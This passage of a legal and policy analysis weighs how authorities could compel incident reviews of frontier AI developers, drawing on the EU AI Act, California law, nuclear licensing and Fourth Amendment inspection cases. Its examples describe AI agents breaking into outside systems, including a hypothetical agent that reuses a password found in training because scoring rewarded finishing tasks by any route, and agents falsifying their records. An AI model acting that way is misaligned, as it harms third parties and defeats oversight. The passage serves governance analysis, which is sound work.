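Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who assess AI systems. The 2025 version of SB 813 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed would have let private organizations apply for state designation as assessors and required them to describe their staff's qualifications, their evaluation methods and their independence from the AI industry. Developers would have chosen whether to seek certification from them. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enroll with a state agency and follow rules on conduct and conflicts of interest. Such measures could supply vetted reviewers for a future review system, but they do not by themselves require a developer to admit one after an incident.

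### What the EU requires, and what OpenAI did

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Code sets a reporting deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. According to Kodama and Chen, the reports must include the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause, any patterns the company has noticed since release, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

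This duty is much closer in substance to an incident review than the short statement California requires, but the developer still does the analysis. OpenAI's 2025 explanation of its overly flattering model would have satisfied such a duty, even though outsiders had no way to test that explanation.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. If it did so under the Code, the Commission should also receive the company's analysis of the cause. The break-in fits the category of a serious cybersecurity breach reasonably well. OpenAI would then have had until about July 25 to report it, five days after confirming its models were responsible. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing that date, because its enforcement powers began only in August.

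It is harder to say whether EU law required the notice. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the attacking agents, but whether that is right might depend on whether the company had developed that model from one already on the market. The argument would not work for GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model behind the other agents.

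### The Commission's power to investigate a model

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the office, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

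Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may do so on either of two grounds:

- **Compliance.** The office wants to know whether the provider has met its duties, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- **Systemic risk.** The office wants to investigate risks at EU level from one of the most capable models, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

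The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation. It can request access, including to source code, through an interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Depending on the findings, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

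If Larkfield's agent used a model on the EU market, these powers would solve several of the problems that METR and Redwood faced. The Commission would choose the experts and set their questions. It could ask for the training documents and the model, even if the model had been deactivated and encrypted, so the experts could rerun the overnight test. Larkfield could challenge the Commission's decisions in court but could not decline to take part.

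The Commission's powers are weaker for reconstructing an incident. Article 92 concerns a model and its risks, while an incident review also has to establish who approved the test, who saw the warnings and why nobody stopped it. The Commission could ask for written answers on these points where they bear on compliance, but neither article gives it an express power to interview employees or search offices. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest online platforms. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish the experts' findings, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit what it could release.

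Neither article requires an evaluation after an incident. An alert from the scientific panel may put pressure on the AI Office, but the office can still decide not to act. GovAI also points out that the reporting rules require neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The EU therefore has much of the legal power needed for compulsory incident review, but no duty to use it. The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to establish a practice.

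The Commission warns in its guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, that companies that have not signed the Code may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test most new frontier models, and the recommended minimum is 20 business days of access. This testing takes place before release, but the developer chooses the evaluators and incidents do not trigger their work.

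### Official investigations under general laws

Some authorities can demand evidence from an AI developer under laws that are not specific to AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. State law lets him issue subpoenas on matters within his jurisdiction, so his investigation does not depend on whether the incident met SB 53's threshold.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has similar powers. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, such as a company misrepresenting its security. Even without suspecting a violation, it can order companies to file special reports on their practices. In 2025 it used that power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions.

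An enforcement investigation has a different purpose from an incident review. Bonta's lawyers need to establish whether OpenAI broke a law and whether they can prove it. They could win a case about misleading security claims without learning why training produced agents that cheated. They could also find an important technical cause and drop the case because OpenAI had broken no law. A settlement may end the matter before anyone publishes findings. OpenAI's lawyers also have good reason to limit what employees volunteer, because each admission could increase the company's liability.

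Even so, an attorney general may learn things that METR and Redwood could not. Proving a violation often depends on what managers knew and when, which was outside the scope of their review. A subpoena could obtain the messages in which staff decided to resume testing on July 7. Enforcement may therefore be better suited to questions about management than about the model, provided that some law makes such decisions relevant.

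Congress investigates to inform legislation, so it could in principle ask directly what caused an incident. Members have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local. A letter from individual members has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress can hold a person who defies it in contempt, but such steps usually need majority support. Committees also seldom have the staff or computing power to examine a thousand agent transcripts or rerun a model.

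GovAI's recommendations would fill several of these gaps. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. The German wiki incident shows the need for this, because authorities cannot investigate a developer they cannot identify. Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures an investigation finds, and a follow-up would check that they had fixed them.

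### Federal requests and voluntary standards

A White House task force's demand for disclosure is not binding unless it rests on a statute. The president can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers, but cannot create a new duty for private companies by announcing one. Developers may still comply because they want government contracts or fear regulation.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, cannot enforce the practices it publishes for AI developers, but state law could make them binding on some companies. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards. If Larkfield committed to a NIST practice on incidents in its framework, it would have to follow that practice or face a penalty.

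Cal OES can also designate federal guidance as an alternative to California's incident reporting rules, if the guidance is intended to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that opts into the designated guidance and then fails to follow it violates SB 53. If NIST included an outside review requirement in such guidance, California could enforce that requirement, but only against developers that had opted in, and any of them could opt out by notifying Cal OES.

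## Could review be made a condition of a license to develop frontier AI?

Congress could make incident review a condition of a license to develop frontier AI. Under nuclear law, a company that wants to run a reactor already has to admit federal inspectors. The main AI proposals don't go this far. Several would require government approval before a developer releases a model, but that would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license the reviewers but only register the developers.

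### How a license makes review enforceable

A licensing authority can check some conditions before it grants the license, such as whether the applicant has competent staff. The important conditions for incident review continue after the license is granted. They require the licensee to report incidents, preserve evidence, answer questions, admit investigators and carry out the corrective measures that follow. If the licensee breaks one of these conditions, the authority can add restrictions to the license instead of suspending or revoking it.

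The authority does not have to show that the licensee caused the incident, because refusing to cooperate is itself a breach of the license. Unlike an agency with only subpoena power, it can also usually issue its own order and leave the licensee to contest it. Whether accepting the license also counts as consent to a search is a separate constitutional question.

### What a nuclear licensee must do after an incident

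The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors under Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, so details of the rules described here may change.

The operator's first duty is to notify the NRC by telephone. Under 10 CFR 50.72, it must call the NRC's operations center within an hour of declaring an emergency, or within four or eight hours for less serious events. It must also keep the line open if the NRC asks.

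The reactor's license holder must then submit a written report within 60 days under 10 CFR 50.73. The report must describe the sequence of events, the cause of each failure or human error if known, the safety consequences, similar past events and the planned corrections. The rule covers events that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if nothing else went wrong, so a near miss can require the same report as an accident.

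Under 10 CFR 50.54(f), the NRC can also require a licensee to answer questions in writing and under oath so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. Unless it is checking compliance with existing requirements, the NRC must first explain why the safety issue justifies the burden. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it used this power to make every US reactor operator reassess its earthquake and flood risks. A licensing authority can therefore apply the lessons of one incident to a whole industry, including companies that did not cause it.

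Under 10 CFR 50.70, the licensee must open its records, premises and activities to NRC inspectors, who do not have to wait for written answers. It must also give the NRC rent-free office space on site. Inspectors assigned to the plant get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees have, once they have identified themselves and met the security and safety rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

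After a serious event, the NRC can send a special team. It chooses among three levels of inquiry, partly by estimating how much the event raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. For the highest level, it picks people who had no significant earlier involvement with the plant, and they can examine whether the NRC's own oversight contributed to the event. These teams mainly establish facts and causes, and the agency decides on penalties separately. These inquiries are the closest nuclear counterpart to an incident review, and they are separate from the peer reviews the nuclear industry runs itself.

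The NRC can then order changes to the license or suspend it. The licensee may demand a hearing, but the order can take effect immediately if public safety requires it.

### The same steps for an AI developer

Suppose Congress had created a similar authority for AI, and Larkfield held a license to train and run frontier models. One condition of the license would require Larkfield to report within eight hours whenever an agent entered an outside system without permission, even if no one was harmed.

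1. **First notice.** At 7 a.m. the engineer finds that the agent has copied the supplier's customer records, and stops the test. Larkfield calls the authority before noon. From that moment it may not delete the logs or alter its stored copy of the model.
2. **Inspection.** Three investigators arrive two days later with the same access as Larkfield's own researchers. They read the full transcript, speak to the engineer without a manager present and rerun the test on Larkfield's computers. The agent uses the password again in six of ten attempts.
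3. **Sworn answers.** The authority asks whether any agent had used a password it found during training, and who knew. Larkfield's head of research states under oath that a monitoring tool flagged two cases three months earlier and that nobody followed them up.
4. **Written report.** By day 60 Larkfield submits its own analysis. It concludes that the scoring system had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any route, including with passwords it came across. The investigators can compare this explanation with their own experiments.
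5. **Corrective order.** The authority amends the license. Larkfield may not test agents with internet access until it has changed the scoring, removed old passwords from its files and passed a repeat of the test. It can contest the order at a hearing, but the restriction applies in the meantime.

If Larkfield had refused to let the investigators in, the authority could have suspended its permission to test agents that week. An authority that could demand sworn answers could also have asked OpenAI why it resumed testing on July 7, a question METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine.

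The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, so an inspector can come to know it well. Larkfield may train several new versions of a model in the time it takes to investigate one. It could also rent computing power in another country, which makes the duty to preserve evidence more important than having an inspector permanently on site.

### Proposals to license developers or models

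In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an AI law under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. As a condition of the license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit companies seeking licenses, and a public database would include significant incidents. The framework did not give the body power to send investigators after an incident, although a bill based on it could have added that power.

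The next proposal focused on the release of models. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), that December. It would have created a review office in the Department of Commerce. A developer would have evaluated its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and sent the office the results. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review them, demanded any further material it considered necessary, and prohibited deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough.

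This power to prohibit deployment resembles a license, but a planned release would have triggered the review. S. 5616 defined deployment as providing access to a model outside the developer's custody. The office could have asked about a past incident if it considered the answer necessary for reviewing a new model. It could not have used the pre-deployment review to investigate a research model that escaped during a test if the developer had no plans to release that model.

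The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would also leave some incidents unreviewed. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, and to information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. The NSA might learn of an incident if the developer substantially changed a released model in response, because the new version would need review, but a developer that withdrew the model would not need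 a new review.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2026 for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and airlines and can ground them. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, leads accident investigations but can only recommend changes. One reason for separating these roles is that an agency that approved a system has an interest in how an inquiry explains its failure. An AI version of the FAA would need either a separate investigator or something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on who may join its most senior investigation teams.

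Anthropic's draft bill gives government less power than a licensing authority would have. According to Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. A developer's refusal to admit an investigator would not by itself meet that test.

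The Trump administration has so far avoided licensing. MeriTalk reports that the president's June 2 executive order on advanced AI sets up voluntary government access to models before release and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the reviewers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they had drafted most of the bill before the attack, as part of a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted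 some flaws fixed.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers. Each tier has to meet the duties of the tiers below it as well as its own:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report incidents within 72 hours; publish a report on each new model | $1 million per violation per day |
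| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register | The same, plus $10,000 a day for operating unregistered |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment | $1 million per violation per day |

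The bill's definition of an incident is much wider than California's. It includes loss of control of a model, even if nobody is injured, and unauthorized access to a model's weights. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Larkfield might have to report its own break-in too, but the bill does not define "loss of control", and Larkfield could argue that it never lost control because it was able to switch the agent off in the morning. The first report would be short, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require more information by regulation, possibly including an analysis of the cause.

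Registration under the bill resembles a license only in part. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. But the statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the registration clause gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete statement or to withdraw it after an incident. The penalty of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

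The bill's actual licensing requirement applies to the IVO. To get a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the IVO has verified fail to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The IVO can avoid this by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer ignored it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers with revocable licenses can keep up with the science better than testing methods written into law.

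### Is continuing assessment the same as incident review?

The IVO would have most of the access an incident review needs. A very large developer would have to give it "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. Confidentiality and security rules would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. The duty extends to risks from models the developer uses only internally.

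Publication terms also matter less here than they did for METR and Redwood, at least for government. The IVO must report at least every six months. It must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings before an official reads them.

Even so, the IVO would have a different job from an incident reviewer. The bill defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. After the break-in at the supplier, Larkfield's IVO could read the logs and interview the engineer. It might then conclude that a few stolen records did not change that balance, without finding out why the agent used the password.

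According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an IVO that finds a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must, on its own initiative, refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million per day, and willful ones would be crimes. But these orders are meant to prevent a catastrophe, and a developer could comply by shutting down the model without explaining what went wrong.

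An IVO may also be poorly placed to investigate a failure it missed. If Larkfield's IVO had approved the company's controls in June and the agent broke out in July, the IVO might lose its license after an honest inquiry, so it would be under pressure to blame bad luck or find that Larkfield had ignored its advice. The developer also retains the IVO, which may make the IVO reluctant to press its client hard. Bringing in people with no earlier involvement, as the NRC does, would deal with the first problem, and paying IVOs through a common fund would reduce the second.

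Congress could turn continuing assessment into incident review with few changes to the bill. The Under Secretary must already set minimum requirements for assessments, and could try to mandate by regulation an inquiry into the cause of every reported loss of control. Putting this in the statute would be safer, because a developer could argue that such a regulation went beyond the bill's definition of an assessment. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes another proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would instead create a board to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI.

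### Trahan's revisions

According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original cosponsors, wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026, Trahan was revising the bill more broadly. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, the new version would expand incident reporting, override only state laws that are less strict, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

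The change on state law may matter most for incident review. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside verification or incident reporting, so a state law requiring developers to admit investigators after an incident would probably have been invalid. The revision would let a state require more of developers than Congress does.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

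### Would a license protect the largest companies?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable AI models, and critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. The cost of nuclear licensing gives some support to the broader worry that licensing excludes new firms. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve a single design. A comparable cost might prevent an AI start-up from ever training a frontier model.

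But that cost came from proving that a design was safe before anyone could build it. A duty to admit investigators costs little until something goes wrong, and a license could include that duty without requiring approval of every model. The NRC already grants some "general licenses" by regulation, with no individual application. Reactor operators, for example, can store spent fuel in approved casks under one if they notify the agency and follow its conditions. A general license for AI could cover any developer that registered and accepted incident review. This would be much fairer to newcomers, but close to an ordinary statutory duty plus a power of suspension.

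Thresholds also protect small companies. A start-up that had spent $200 million would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers and would only have to report incidents and publish information about its models. But a small company could still have a serious incident. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the Under Secretary could not easily respond if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

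### Is the threat of revocation believable?

A license is of limited use if everyone knows the authority will never revoke it. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by December 31 so that inspectors could look for cracks. The operator objected, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining in one place. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the financial impact on the company. An authority overseeing a widely used AI developer could face even more pressure to delay enforcement.

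The NRC has also acted firmly. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant did not restart for about two years. Davis-Besse also stayed closed until 2004 after its damage was discovered. Suspension is therefore a realistic threat when the evidence is embarrassing enough, but a less reliable one before an investigation, when the authority may have only a suspicion.

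The best reply is to give the authority milder sanctions that it would be willing to use. If Larkfield withheld its training records, the authority could begin with a deadline and daily fines, then stop Larkfield from testing the type of agent involved, then suspend all new training. Customers could keep using Larkfield's existing models throughout, whereas shutting down a reactor cuts off its electricity. OpenAI itself stopped training and inference after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests a large developer can survive a temporary halt.

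The FRONTIER Act has part of such a scale. A developer that denied an IVO access could be fined up to $365 million over a year for a single continuing violation, about a ninth of the average yearly spending needed to enter the top tier. But after fines, the executive branch's next step is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe. Fathom, otherwise a strong supporter of the Act, wants government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early. A power to restrict one activity when a developer obstructs an inquiry would provide much of what is missing between fines and an emergency order. Investigators would still need a subpoena or search power if the developer would rather have the activity suspended than hand over its logs.

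### Does anyone have the capacity to do this?

A licensing authority needs staff who understand what they inspect. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill puts a new Under Secretary in charge of nearly everything and never mentions CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing center for testing AI models. According to the essay, CAISI, which has recently lost senior staff, will probably achieve little, but a new office is unlikely to do better. Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

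Methods for assessing frontier AI are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that one proposed federal framework depends on evaluations and audits whose methods do not yet exist. This is a serious problem for licenses that require a developer to prove a model safe in advance, but less of a problem for incident review, because investigators have a particular event to explain and can start with its records. METR and Redwood reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack without an agreed standard for such work.

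### Open-weight and foreign developers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Revoking the developer's license afterward would not recall the copies. If one of those copies caused harm, whoever ran it would have the logs, and that person might be impossible to find. The developer would still have the training data and records, so an authority could at least investigate why the model behaved as it did. The authority could also attach conditions to the release. S. 5616 expressly treated the release of an open-source model as deployment.

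A license condition would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. A US authority could not send inspectors into the Chinese company DeepSeek's offices without China's permission, and DeepSeek would not need a US license to train a model in China. The authority would have to rely mainly on controlling access to the American market. S. 5616 covered models accessible to US users wherever their developers were based, and it would have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check their foreign customers' identities. Such measures would be less of a deterrent to companies that can do without American customers or hardware.

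A license can be worth having even if it misses some developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do business in the United States. A stronger objection is that strict conditions might push developers to train their models abroad. Applying the rule to every company that sells in the United States would reduce that incentive, since a developer would have the same duty to admit investigators wherever it trained its models.

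## Does accepting a license count as consent to inspection?

A company that takes a license knows that inspectors may come, but US courts have seldom treated that knowledge as consent in the ordinary sense. When the Supreme Court has let officials inspect a licensed business without a warrant, it has relied mainly on the statute behind the license. The difference would matter to Larkfield, because true consent would let the authority search as widely as the license allowed. A search based on a statute must satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches and usually requires a judge's warrant. The amendment protects business premises and records as well as homes.

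Legal scholars appear to have published little in 2025 or 2026 that applies the inspection cases to AI developers, so the argument has to rely on analogies to gun shops, mines, junkyards and hotels.

### The gun dealer who unlocked his storeroom

The best authority for implied consent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A police officer and a Treasury agent visited a pawnshop operator who had a federal license to sell sporting weapons. The agent inspected the dealer's books and asked to see a locked storeroom. He had no warrant, but when the dealer asked about one, the agent handed him a copy of the section of the Gun Control Act that allowed inspections during business hours. The dealer replied, "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," and unlocked the door. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the dealer had no license to possess.

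The Court upheld the search, reasoning that someone who chooses a heavily regulated business and accepts a federal license knows that officials will inspect his records and stock. The government also sent every dealer a compilation of the rules each year, so dealers knew what inspectors were allowed to do.

This reasoning fits a frontier developer fairly well. Larkfield's lawyers would read an inspection clause before the company applied for a license, and a company that spends billions on training could hardly claim not to know about it. Larkfield would also have benefited from the license for months or years, and it seems unfair for the company to keep that benefit but refuse an inspection when one is needed.

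However, the Court wrote in the same opinion that the legality of such a search "depends not on consent but on the authority of a valid statute." The dealer would have faced prosecution if he had refused, and the Court compared him to a householder who steps aside for police with a warrant. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, thought the dealer's consent was coerced, since he gave way only to a claim of legal authority. The majority could accept that and still uphold the search, because its reasoning did not depend on his consent. *Biswell* therefore supports inspection as a condition of a licensed trade, but it does not show that a license can authorize a search that would otherwise be unreasonable.

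### How the exception grew and then narrowed

Two years earlier, in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the Court had considered a case in which federal inspectors broke into a caterer's locked storeroom and seized illegal liquor. It held that Congress could authorize liquor inspections without a warrant because governments had supervised the trade for centuries. But Congress had made it an offense to refuse entry and had not authorized inspectors to force their way in, so this search was unlawful. Under an AI statute that only fined developers for refusing a review, investigators could probably report the refusal but not seize the servers.

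The U.S. Supreme Court limited the warrant exception for closely regulated industries in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A workplace safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, with no warrant and no complaint to investigate, and the owner, Bill Barlow, turned him away. The government argued that Barlow should have expected inspections because federal labor law had long regulated businesses in interstate commerce. The Court disagreed and required a warrant. It accepted that a person who enters the liquor or firearms trade "in effect consents" to its restrictions, but wrote that only "the most fictional sense of voluntary consent" could come from doing business across state lines. This weakens any theory that Larkfield consents to inspection just by training a model.

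Although the inspectors lost the case, they could still get a warrant by showing that they had selected the business under reasonable standards. They did not need evidence that it had broken a rule.

*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) widened the exception again. The Court upheld warrantless inspections of mines and quarries under a federal law that required at least two visits a year to surface mines and four to underground ones. If an owner refused entry, the government had to seek a court order. The Court also said that how long an industry had been regulated was not decisive. If it were, the Court reasoned, officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant, however carefully the law was written.

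Five plainclothes officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They checked the identification numbers of several cars and parts against a police computer, found that some were stolen, and arrested him. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the inspection, although New York had authorized such inspections only three years before the visit.

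In the most recent of these cases, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a provision of a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused risked arrest on the spot, six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court ruled this way because owners had no chance to have a neutral decisionmaker review the demand before they faced a penalty. Rory Little wrote in *Opinion analysis*, a commentary published the same day, that the Court appeared to restrict its earlier doctrine on closely regulated industries.

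### Is frontier AI development a closely regulated industry?

An industry is closely regulated if its history of regulation or its danger gives its members little reason to expect privacy from inspectors. Officials can inspect a business in such an industry without a warrant if the statute meets the further requirements in *Burger*. Any other business must normally have a chance for review before the inspection, which the Los Angeles hotels did not have.

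The U.S. Supreme Court counted only four closely regulated industries in *Patel*: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that lower courts had recognized many more, including pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, notes that three federal appeals courts applied the reasoning of *Biswell* to food and drug inspections. But another appeals court held in *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019) that medicine as a whole is not closely regulated, even though every doctor needs a license and must follow many rules.

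Frontier AI development would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. No federal license exists, and the state laws mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks they write themselves and to report certain incidents. Los Angeles hotels had to hold a license, collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards, yet the Court found nothing that set them apart from numerous other businesses.

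A new licensing law might change this, and the government's strongest argument would be that frontier AI is dangerous. In a footnote to *Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Court distinguished hotels from the four recognized industries because hotels are "not intrinsically dangerous", although criminals can misuse them. A developer would argue that AI models are like hotels, since most people use them for harmless work. The Hugging Face attack makes that comparison harder to defend, because the agents broke in without any criminal customer directing them. The government could also use the remark about nuclear power to answer the objection that the industry is too new.

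However, Congress could not settle the matter just by writing an inspection clause. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, called it "obvious bootstrapping" to cite the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation. He thought registration and record-keeping were not enough either, and pointed out that New York City licensed bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths and coffeehouses. His view did not prevail in *Burger*, but the majority in *Patel* approved of Los Angeles's decision not to argue that the challenged ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated.

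The junkyard majority also relied on history, treating car dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years. AI development did not grow out of a long-regulated trade, so a licensing law would need substantial rules on how developers work, such as how they contain agents, secure weights, qualify staff and retain logs. The mining law upheld in 1981 had detailed safety rules of this kind. The FRONTIER Act is thin by comparison, since its registration statement consists mainly of names and addresses, though its rules on outside assessment would help. Even with a fuller scheme, a court could reasonably find that the exception applies or that it doesn't, so it would be risky to draft a review power that depends on it.

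A state constitution could also limit inspections under a state license. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution and struck down the same junkyard inspection provision. If New York made its new AI office a licensing authority, the state constitution might forbid inspections that federal law allowed.

### Testing a clause that says "at any time"

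Even if Congress created a license for frontier developers and a court agreed that the industry was closely regulated, a license condition allowing reviewers to "examine the licensee's records at any time" would still have to meet three requirements from *Burger*.

**A substantial government interest.** The government must have an important reason for regulating the industry. Courts have accepted the prevention of violent crime, mining accidents and car theft. Preventing AI agents from attacking other companies' systems should also qualify, and a developer would probably not contest this point much.

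**Inspections without a warrant must be necessary.** In the gun and junkyard cases, the Court thought surprise inspections were essential because dealers can move weapons and stolen parts quickly. A developer's logs are even easier to delete. But the Court rejected a similar argument from Los Angeles about hotel registers, because it would apply to any record-keeping rule. Police could get a warrant without telling the owner, or guard the register until a hearing.

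An AI authority would have a better argument than the city did, but only for some of the evidence. Chip memory is short-lived and agents sometimes falsify their own records, so even an honest developer could lose evidence unintentionally. But surprise would help little once Larkfield has itself reported the break-in and expects investigators. An order to preserve the evidence would remove most of the risk of losing it, and a judge could then consider any objection while the logs stayed where they were.

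To be an adequate substitute for a warrant, the statute must make clear to the business that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope. New York's statute confined inspections to business hours and to vehicles, parts and records covered by the licensing law. It did not cap the number of visits, and the Court did not require a cap. The hotel ordinance failed partly because officers could decide which hotels to search, and when, without any standard to guide them. The phrase "at any time" in Larkfield's clause causes the most trouble under this requirement. The clause has no limit on time or purpose, and "records" might cover customers' private conversations that have nothing to do with the break-in.

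The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the same phrase more carefully. It would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer "at any time", but only for listed purposes, such as monitoring significant changes in risk, including after a critical safety incident. The phrase covers when the Under Secretary may order an assessment, and the verifier's access would still be limited to what the work reasonably requires.

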